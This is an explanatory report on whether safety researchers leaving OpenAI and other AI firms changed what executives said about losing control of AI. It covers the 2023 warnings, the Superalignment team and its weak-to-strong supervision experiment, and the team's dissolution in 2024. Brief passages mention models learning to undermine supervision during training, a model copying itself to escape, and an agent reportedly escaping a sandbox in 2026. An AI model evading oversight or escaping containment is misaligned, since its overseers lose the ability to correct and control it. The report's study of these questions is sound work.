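# Departures of AI safety researchers and their effect on what company leaders say about losing control of AI

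## How safety staff can influence what executives say

Since 2023, many researchers who worried about misaligned AI have left the companies that build the most capable AI systems, some in open protest. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. These researchers most wanted to prevent loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. In the years after the departures began, some executives said less in public about that danger. By late 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were warning of it again. The executives may have gone quiet because the people who used to press the subject had left, but other explanations fit the same order of events, and a good explanation also has to account for why the warnings resumed.

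Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Greg Brockman is its president. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with all three. Safety researchers at these companies work mainly on preventing harm from AI. That harm may be toxic output, help with making weapons, or loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in most or all important tasks. Someone who resigns "over safety" may be worried about any of these harms, and may never have done safety work.

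Definitions of loss of control differ, too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses a graded scale, on which level 5 means that control mechanisms have failed fundamentally and corrective measures no longer work. It considers gradual loss of control more likely than sudden loss. If so, there may be no single event that forces a chief executive to raise the subject. Deciding when an executive has raised it also takes some judgement. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, a 2026 post, says that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". That sentence affirms a goal, and a reader could easily miss that anyone thinks the goal might not be met.

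*Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of what the world's largest companies say publicly about AI risks, estimated that 62% of the top 1,000 acknowledge none. Developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most, but companies across the whole sample rarely mentioned misalignment. Because silence is normal in business, it is as important to explain why AI executives once talked about losing control as why they stopped.

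### Where a concern enters a public statement

A warning in a chief executive's speech may come from the chief executive or from someone whose job gives them the chance to add it.

A research lead can influence what executives say through research results and sometimes by co-signing public statements. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a text on superintelligence with Altman and Brockman, which The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* summarised. Jakub Pachocki later became chief scientist, and in 2026 he and Altman set out the company's goals, according to Amir in *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. Chief scientists seem to join the chief executive in such statements because of their position, regardless of their views on risk.

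A policy adviser has access to company leaders but little other power, so the adviser's influence depends on the chief executive. OpenAI's chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, described his path to this kind of role on OpenAI's forum. He said he moved from technical safety research to "bigger picture stuff", including a year as head of mission alignment spent on international security and on risks that present safety frameworks may not cover.

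Board members can dismiss the chief executive, so even a mild comment from one of them carries weight. The communications chief controls wording and timing, and can strengthen a warning or delete it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), and of the growing influence of communications staff. His is only one account, and he had left unhappy, but it does identify communications staff as people who could remove a warning. Disputes between camps go to a senior executive. At OpenAI, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer until autumn 2024, often had to adjudicate between safety researchers and the commercial team, Fortune (2024) reported in a later article.

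Usually, a leader's statement begins as a draft, receives comments and objections, and ends as a text the leader approves. In one unusually well-documented case, Altman sent reviewers a draft of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* before publishing it in February 2023. In the final post, he thanked ten of them by name, along with "the OpenAI team". Two of the ten, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, sat on OpenAI's board. Another was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Soares then published *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which he marked where the final version differed from the draft. Altman had cut some text and reworded some sentences to allow for more views, sometimes including Soares's. Soares thought Altman had not moved much on the important disagreements.

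A reviewer can therefore change an executive's wording without persuading them. If departing staff had shaped only the wording, the executive's warnings should fade as soon as someone else takes over the editing. If they had persuaded the executive, the warnings should continue after they leave, and should appear in unscripted interviews as well as in heavily edited posts.

Statements that safety staff secure in this way can help them later. Altman's post says that as its systems get closer to AGI, OpenAI is "becoming increasingly cautious" about creating and deploying models, and that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms from deployment shifted. An employee who objects to a hurried launch can quote the post to executives.

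Safety staff also influence leaders by briefing them before hearings and interviews, and by publishing research that leaders must then cite or answer. This influence is hard to infer from the dates of public statements. On 23 November 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Pachocki had proposed shared limits on AI development, with a common yardstick for measuring progress. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman backed the same yardstick a week later. Pachocki may have persuaded them, but the three may just as well have agreed on everything beforehand and let him speak first.

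### Staying, protesting and leaving

The possibility that staff will leave underlies all of this influence. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of that choice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty keeps them inside for longer, which gives voice more time to work.

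Exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) can help or hinder each other. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this as a game in which leaders can prevent a damaging exit by choosing a different policy. Voice also has downsides for members, but it gets them a share of what both sides save when nobody leaves. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing a respected researcher would do a company 10 units of harm through delay and bad press, while adding a blunt paragraph about loss of control would do 2. The leader should add the paragraph and avoid 8 units of harm, provided the researcher is ready to leave and the leader believes it. If the paragraph would scare off an investor worth 15 units, the leader does better to let the researcher leave.

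Once people do leave, they can no longer use the threat of leaving, and the organisation has lost its critics. Hirschman's example in the book was the Nigerian railways, where the customers who cared most about good service, and who would have pressed managers to improve it, switched to trucks. The same can happen with a company's staff. If 30 out of 100 employees share a worry and 20 of those 30 resign, the worried share drops from 30% to 12.5% even though no one has changed their mind, and those who still object have fewer allies in each meeting.

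Hirschman came to think that the book had understated the importance of voice. In a 1980 essay, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman argued that people protest more readily when the public interest is at stake, because taking part can then feel like a reward instead of a chore. Drivers who would switch makes over an ugly car, for example, will complain about a dangerous one. Voice also suits problems that the producer does not yet know how to solve, since a complaint gives details that a silent exit does not. Alignment is both unsolved and a matter of public interest, so by this reasoning alignment researchers would be expected to argue for a long time before they leave, and a leader may have stopped listening well before they resign.

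The essay also warns that when dissatisfied customers move between equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and none of them learns that anything is wrong. Researchers who move between AI companies might have the same effect. But they also take their opinions with them, so a departure from one company could make another company's leader more outspoken.

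Employees who protest internally also take risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives several reasons why employees may censor themselves in front of outside reviewers: everyone at the company gains from a product launch or a higher valuation, confidentiality agreements are frightening, and proof that a company knew of a harm and did nothing can establish negligence in court. Much of this presumably applies to a blunt internal memo too. Formal reporting channels offer limited protection. OpenAI's safety framework lets any employee report suspected violations under a "Raising Concerns Policy", but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 25% for speak-up culture because the policy guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. Some employees remain afraid even when they speak as part of a large group. In July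 2026, 1,134 people signed a statement by AI company employees on pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. In the copy of the list made by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously.

Leaving can also draw more attention to a person's concerns. Jan Leike was a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024 and criticised the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded in a public statement, which Neowin printed in *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. In February 2026, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* counted at least four senior people "loud quitting" from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week or so, one with a two-page letter and one with a newspaper op-ed.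 A resignation therefore removes a safety advocate from the meetings where people write speeches, but it may also force the chief executive to talk about safety, at least for a few weeks.

### The explanations and what they predict

Executives may have spoken less about losing control of AI because the staff who pressed the subject had left or lost influence. Alternatively, a change in leaders' priorities or circumstances, such as a need for investment or stronger competition, may have caused both the departures and the change in what leaders said. New evidence about how AI systems behave may also have directly made leaders more or less worried.

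| | Departure | Common cause | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Warnings fade after the staff leave or lose influence | Leaders change course first; resignations and silence follow in either order | Warnings rise or fall after test results and incidents |
| Authorship | The leavers drafted, edited or briefed for the old warnings | Leaders wrote the warnings themselves, or now overrule safety staff who are still there | Leaders cite the findings, whoever holds the pen |
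| Differences between companies | Companies that lose such staff go quiet; companies that keep or hire them do not | Companies under the same pressure go quiet together, whatever their turnover | Companies with similar findings speak alike |
| What would count against it | Equal silence at companies that lost nobody; warnings that return although concerned staff have regained no influence | Leaders whose priorities and circumstances stay the same fall silent only when one particular person goes | Warnings that change when no finding has, or that run against the findings |

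Some evidence weakly favours a common cause. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) scored texts by seven AI leaders, including Google's Sundar Pichai, for adherence to a strongly pro-technology outlook. Five of the seven moved towards it over time, and four of those five also became less balanced. Separate resignations are unlikely to have pushed so many people the same way. But the score does not measure talk of losing control, the sample is only seven people, and, according to the paper, understanding the motives behind such shifts takes close reading.

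The departure and evidence explanations are harder to separate than they appear in the table. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. An event like that could alarm a chief executive who had never met an alignment researcher. But most findings are less dramatic, and it is usually a safety researcher who designs the test, notices the odd result and reports it to executives. A company that has lost safety researchers may find fewer problems because it has fewer people looking for them.

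### An invented resignation

Take an imaginary company, Northmoor, whose chief executive gives ten speeches in each half of the year. From January to June, six of them mention the danger of losing control of AI. The head of alignment resigns on 30 June. From July to December, one speech mentions it. At least three histories could lie behind those numbers:

- The head of alignment had written the passage on control for every speech, and the new speechwriter leaves it out.
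- In April the chief executive set out to raise money, moved computing power from alignment to products, and told the communications office to talk about customers from the summer onwards. The head of alignment resigned over the computing power.
- In May the company's models accepted shutdown in every internal test. The chief executive stopped worrying. The head of alignment thought the tests too easy, lost the argument and left.

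In all three cases, an outsider sees six speeches that mention losing control of AI before the resignation and one after it. Saying that the resignation caused the drop means that the number would have stayed near six if the head of alignment had stayed. That is true in the speechwriter's case, but in the other two the chief executive had already decided to drop the passage and would have done so anyway.

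Comparing Northmoor with another company helps a little. Suppose Southmoor, a competitor that lost nobody, went from six such speeches to two. Northmoor's count fell by five and Southmoor's by four, so the resignation would account for a drop of one speech. This estimate assumes that both companies faced the same pressures and neither copied the other. The resignation had a larger effect if Southmoor's chief executive went quiet because Northmoor's had, and a smaller one if Northmoor was shorter of money and its head of alignment left for that reason.

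Dated drafts would be stronger evidence of whether a departure changed what an executive said. If the passage on control disappeared from the drafts in May, a resignation on 30 June cannot have caused the removal, though a loss of influence in April might have. The departure explanation reasonably includes lost influence, since people tend to argue for a long time before they leave. But its defenders then need separate evidence of when the influence was lost, such as the week in which the head of alignment stopped receiving drafts. Without it, they could count any silence before a resignation as support for their explanation.

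## 2023: safety leaders write OpenAI's warnings

If OpenAI's executives said less about losing control of AI because safety staff left, those staff should have contributed to the earlier warnings. The main warnings date from 2023. Altman published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February and testified to the US Senate in May. Later in May he signed both OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) and the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction written by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. In July OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023).

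| Date in 2023 | Statement | Who signed or spoke | Who else had a known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | *Planning for AGI and beyond* | Altman | Ten named reviewers and "the OpenAI team" |
| 16 May | Senate testimony | Altman | Nobody named |
| 22 May | *Governance of superintelligence* | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Six people whom the signers thanked |
| 30 May | *Statement on AI Risk* | Altman, Sutskever, Murati and many people outside OpenAI | The Center for AI Safety, which wrote it |
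| 5 July | *Introducing Superalignment* | Leike, Sutskever | Leopold Aschenbrenner and other team members |

Altman put his name to four of the five. The exception, the July announcement, is also the bluntest about losing control.

### What Altman said alone

Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI had any staff to prompt him. In 2015, the year the company began, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In January 2023 he said that if AI goes badly, "it's lights-out for all of us" (Bove 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT*). That was five months before the Superalignment team existed, but OpenAI already had an alignment team, so the remark doesn't show what Altman would have said without one. The 2015 post does show that he could raise the subject without employees pressing him, though not how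 often he would have returned to it.

The February text is harder to attribute to one person. According to Soares's comparison in *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's draft already contained the promise to "operate as if these risks are existential" and the sentence about the grievous harm that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause, so outside reviewers of that draft supplied neither. Soares did not assume that Altman had written the whole draft himself, and praised "whatever process/author drafted the especially reasonable paragraphs".

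The reviewers may have influenced smaller changes. Soares objected that AI capabilities were far ahead of alignment, and the final version has a new sentence on the need to speed up safety progress relative to capability progress. Soares also doubted OpenAI's existing alignment plan, and Altman deleted a sentence that referred to it. Nine other people were reviewing the draft, so Soares may not have prompted either change.

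The remedy proposed in the February text probably did come from OpenAI's alignment researchers. The company planned to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models, and later to help think of better alignment techniques. This closely follows "Our approach to alignment research", a plan it had published in 2022. It is still unclear where the warning itself came from.

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that regrets nothing about its past, plans no change in the present, and promises to handle everything superbly at some unspecified later date. If Alexander was right, the warning committed Altman to little at the time, so nobody had to force him to give it.

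Altman was more guarded in the Senate. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) has separate parts on privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation and cybersecurity. It touches on loss of control when it mentions that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had tested whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously. It also repeats, nearly word for word, the February promise to be "increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of" models. The testimony probably reuses company language, so Altman may not have written it himself, even though it is in the first person.

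According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman did not correct the misreading. He talked about employment and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, an AI critic who was also testifying, then pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks AI will bring lots of great new jobs* noted the contrast with an interview earlier that year, in which he had called human extinction the worst case.

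Altman became more specific after Senator John Kennedy raised extinction. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that some people in AI might use it to kill everyone, deliberately or not, and to propose two or three reforms. Altman wanted a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests for dangerous capabilities. As an example, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild", which is a loss-of-control scenario. But when Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should bring a model under the licensing rules, Altman named manipulating people and helping to create new biological agents.

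At the hearing in the spring of 2023, when Sutskever and Leike were both at OpenAI, Altman passed over the subject of losing control of AI in front of an audience that was worried about jobs. It is fairer to compare a Senate appearance from 2025 with this hearing than with a blog post from 2023, which would make him seem to have changed more than he did.

### Warnings with several signers

In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They wanted an international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the largest projects. They said that making a superintelligence safe was still an open technical problem. They also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the most capable systems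 improve each year, an idea that became known as pacing three years later.

Altman and Brockman backed shared limits again in November 2026, long after Sutskever had left, which counts against the idea that he merely talked them into signing in 2023. He may have persuaded them so thoroughly that they kept the view after he left, or they may have held it all along. Brockman, at least, raised superintelligence without a co-signer in May 2023, when he told a San Francisco conference that it was time to think about it, according to Goldman Sachs' *OpenAI co-founder says international cooperation is needed as we move toward 'superintelligence'* (2023).

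Safety and policy staff had access to this text. Most of the February reviewers worked outside OpenAI, but all six people thanked in May were OpenAI staff or directors. Miles Brundage, Jade Leung and Anna Makanju worked on policy, Helen Toner sat on the board, and John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba were co-founders. It is unclear from the acknowledgement what any of them changed.

The signers also had commercial reasons to be comfortable with the warning, which concerned superintelligence and proposed no restrictions on ChatGPT. OpenAI proposed no licences or audits for models below a high capability threshold, and compared the risks of existing systems with those of other internet technologies.

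The extinction statement came out eight days later. Its signers agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed, but no leader from Meta did. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had left Google that month, also signed. The Center for AI Safety lists Sutskever, Murati, Schulman and Zaremba from OpenAI as signers too.

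The sentence is weaker evidence about loss of control than it looks, because it gives no cause for the extinction. Someone worried only about engineered diseases could sign it. It is also poor evidence of what OpenAI's safety staff achieved, since outsiders wrote it and the heads of two competing companies also signed it. The three chief executives had different staff, but they shared the conditions of spring 2023, when ChatGPT was six months old and senators were asking them about the dangers. If those conditions helped produce the warnings, a later change in conditions could have helped end the warnings.

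### What the Superalignment team promised

Safety staff clearly wrote the July announcement, in which Leike and Sutskever warned that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They admitted that OpenAI had no way to steer or control such a system, or to stop it "from going rogue". The company was aligning its models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad, which they could not reliably do for a system much smarter than they are. In a footnote, they also warned that models might learn to detect and undermine supervision during training.

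Sutskever, still chief scientist, made the problem his main research focus and co-led the team with Leike, the head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence. Their definition of a solution included evidence that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers. They called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and did not guarantee success.

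OpenAI also promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the effort over those four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company secured more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, for example, the promise would be worth 20 units. If it then secured another 400, those 20 would be only 4% of the total. The 20% was also for superintelligence alignment in general, to which OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, so the Superalignment team could not necessarily claim all of it. Still, the public number gave Leike and Sutskever something to hold the company to. OpenAI fell short of it and dissolved the team within a year.

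The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on aligning more capable systems. To do this, the team needed a way to train models on tasks that people struggle to judge, partly by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. It would then automatically search the trained model for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

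Critics had already objected to the central idea. In *A challenge for AGI organizations*, Rob Bensinger described the company's earlier plan as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". His colleagues Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with the approach, but they praised OpenAI for publishing a plan and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Commenting on Altman's draft, Soares wrote that the approach basically fails unless the early systems are already very aligned. If the first automated researcher is subtly misaligned, people cannot trust its work on the next system and may be unable to check it themselves.

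### A weak supervisor for a strong model

The team's best-known experiment tested part of this problem. Nobody could study people supervising a superhuman AI, because none existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model in place of the people and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

For each task they trained the small model on correct answers and measured how well it did. They had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model on those labels. Finally, they trained the large model on correct answers to find out how well it could do with good supervision. From the three scores they calculated the performance gap recovered:

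performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the small model, the supervisor, gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%. A student that scores 75% has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or half of the gap. A student that scores 60% is no better than its supervisor and has recovered none of it.

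The student almost always beat its supervisor. The researchers thought this happened because a large model has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text, so the labels only have to bring out what it knows. But the size of the gain depended heavily on the task:

- On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, released in 2019.
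- On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size.
- On predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

The poor result on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer was the most worrying. Such predictions are a central step in RLHF, so the method did worst on the task closest to its intended use.

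Burns and colleagues then tried to improve on simple training. For the language questions, they added a term that rewards the student for keeping to its own confident answers. If the supervisor labels a glowing film review as negative but the student assigns a very high probability to positive, ordinary training pushes the student towards the mistake, and the extra term counteracts this. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, a chain of models of increasing size, each supervising the next, worked better than having a small model supervise a much larger one directly, but the chain gave no improvement on ChatGPT preferences. Extra training on the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the human ratings, improved the preference results by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

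When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. With unlimited data and simple training, the student should end up as a perfect copy of the supervisor, and no more accurate. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

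Burns and colleagues gave two main reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, a superhuman model trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their errors, so it might imitate its human supervisors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model. Second, GPT-4 had read plenty of text by people who could already do these tasks, but no one can write superhuman answers for a future model to learn from. The team began to address the second problem by using AlexNet, a much older system, to supervise an image model whose initial training had included no classification labels. The image model still did considerably better than AlexNet.

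Later theory supported the warning about overtraining. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and traced the main limits to the supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to do well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that when it is 80% confident, it is right about 80% of the time. The student should also stop training before it fits the supervisor's labels too closely. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proved that under certain assumptions the student improves on its supervisor by at least the amount they disagree. For example, if the supervisor's error is 10 and they disagree by 3, the student's error is at most 7.

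This result offers limited reassurance about superintelligence, because the student's gain is guaranteed only under the paper's assumptions and a good outcome still depends on a decent supervisor. Leike and Sutskever worried that people would be poor supervisors of a system far smarter than themselves.

The 2023 experiment also led Burns and colleagues to warn that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. The twelve authors included Leike and Sutskever but not Altman. They thanked Pachocki, who later became chief scientist, for technical advice, so at least one senior person who stayed knew the work well. Altman's statement to an interviewer that AI might kill everyone didn't require a safety team, but he needed one to find out that a strong model recovers only about a tenth of the performance gap on the task that matters most for aligning ChatGPT.

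## November 2023 to May 2024: the end of the Superalignment team

The Superalignment team lasted just over ten months. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, the same week that both of the team's leaders resigned and one of them accused the company of neglecting safety. Staff can lose influence long before they leave, and the team's troubles seem to have begun at least six months earlier.

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within a week. Sutskever, a board member, had helped organise the dismissal. He then supported Altman's return because most of the staff were threatening to quit and he feared that "the company would be destroyed", according to *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, three of the four directors who had removed Altman, lost their seats. Toner and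 McCauley had both reviewed the draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, so OpenAI lost two directors who had commented on Altman's public statements and could also dismiss him. Altman told staff, in a message that OpenAI published, that he and Sutskever were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there. Sutskever never returned to work, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources said he had no access to the Superalignment team's work after Thanksgiving and denied reports that he was leading the team remotely.

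### The dispute over computing power

That left Leike to run the team. Its experiments required graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI systems, and OpenAI's leadership decided who got them. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work described the process to Kahn anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI reassessed computing budgets every quarter, and the team's budget was far smaller than the 2023 pledge had led its members to expect. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" computing power between budgets, but executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

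Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. Leike had seemed happy with it in July 2023, when he wrote that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). But one of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the figure, and suggested three possible readings. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023:

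| What the pledge might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% a year, adding up to 20% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% a year at first, then the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

OpenAI was breaking its promise from the start if it meant 20 units every year. But if it meant to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it could have given the team a single unit by July 2024 and still kept the promise in 2027. All of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20%, but the article does not give the share it did receive. A plan to provide most of the computing power later does less to explain why executives refused requests for more from a team that had used very little of what was promised.

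William Saunders, who had worked on the team, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) supports the general complaint but gives no percentage either.

In the summer of 2024, a group of senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage of its computing resources went to safety research, according to the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to allocate 20% to safety-related research over several years (NDTV, 2024). Because he said yes, he did not have to give the current percentage. Kwon also wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one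 team.

The original announcement supports only part of Kwon's account. The pledge did cover many teams, but only their work on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI described making ChatGPT and other current models safer as separate work that was already under way. Under Kwon's broader wording, work to stop ChatGPT from giving abusive answers could count towards the 20%.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said access got worse after the November fight between Altman and the board. One said the team had faced the same problems from the beginning. Both accounts could be true if an early shortage got worse after November. The sources also said Sutskever had been the only member with enough political capital to win arguments over computing power.

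When the team's chip shortage began matters for explaining what executives later said in public. If it began after November 2023, it would fit the broader form of the departure explanation, which includes lost influence, because the team lost its resources after Sutskever lost his standing. If it began in the summer of 2023, OpenAI was underfunding the team in the same months that it was publishing its strongest warnings. In that case safety staff could get a warning published even when they couldn't get chips, so a refused request for chips in early 2024 would be weak evidence of how much influence they had over public statements.

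### The first to go

Saunders resigned on 15 February 2024 and at first declined to explain why. Seven months later, he told the Senate that he had lost faith that OpenAI by itself would make responsible decisions about AGI.

In April, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the team, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers for feedback. He had also sent the board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, including Chinese ones. He said that the memo caused tension between the board and OpenAI's leadership, that human resources warned him about it, and that the company told him it was a major reason for his firing. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with the memo.

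It is hard to choose between these accounts, because both sides agree that Aschenbrenner shared something with outsiders but disagree about how sensitive it was and why the company acted. Saunders gave some support to the security worry when he testified that, for long periods, he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen GPT-4. His testimony does not show why OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner's memo was also about theft, and neither side described the dispute as one over public warnings about losing control of AI. Still, a colleague deciding whether to send the board a critical memo might have hesitated after the firing in April.

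Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left OpenAI the same month because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. By mid-May, seven safety researchers were known to have left within six months, according to the blog post *OpenAI Exodus*. They included Sutskever, Leike and Pavel Izmailov, a lead author of the weak-to-strong paper. Four of that paper's twelve authors had left within about five months of its publication. None of the three people named on the July 2023 announcement of the team still worked at OpenAI.

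### 14 to 18 May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, on Monday 13 May. Sutskever announced his departure the next day. In a farewell post, he said he trusted the company to make AGI "both safe and beneficial", and he praised Altman, Brockman, Murati and his successor as chief scientist, Pachocki. Fortune (2024) took the post to suggest that he was leaving for a project of his own and not over safety, and he did later found a company.

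Sutskever's farewell post is a poor guide to what he thought. OpenAI's exit contracts restricted criticism, and in 2026 he testified that Altman's conduct had been "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. He had spent a year gathering evidence of what he considered Altman's dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). So he had serious doubts about Altman well before he wrote the post, though they concerned honesty and management more than the technical problem of alignment.

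Altman and Brockman also wrote long, warm farewells, which *OpenAI Exodus* reprints in full. Altman praised Sutskever's vision and his concern for humanity's future, and predicted that Pachocki would lead "rapid and safe progress". Brockman recalled raising money and designing OpenAI's for-profit arm with Sutskever. Neither mentioned aligning superintelligence, which Sutskever had made his main research focus the previous July. Farewells usually avoid difficult subjects, so they may have left it out only to be polite.

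Leike resigned within days of Sutskever, announcing it in a two-word post. Bloomberg reported that Sutskever's exit was the last straw for him. On Friday 17 May, Leike explained his decision in a long thread on X. Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would merge it into its wider research, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*.

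In reply, Altman agreed with Leike that there was "a lot more to do" and promised a longer post. Brockman published that post, signed by both men, on Saturday.

### What Leike complained about

Leike began by thanking his colleagues and listing the team's work. He then wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in recent years.

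Leike's complaint about computing power fits what the five sources told Kahn, that access got worse after November. His complaint about culture covers a longer period, going back at least into 2023, when Altman was testifying about AI risk and signing a statement on extinction. If Leike was right, OpenAI was already putting products ahead of safety while its leaders publicly warned about the dangers, so their warnings that year would be a poor measure of how much weight safety had inside the company.

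Loss of control was the main reason Leike gave for urgency. He wrote that people urgently needed to work out how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and that building such machines was "inherently dangerous". But superalignment was only one of eight subjects he wanted more work on, along with others such as security, monitoring, confidentiality and AI's effects on society. Most of the others would matter to an AI company even without the prospect of superintelligence.

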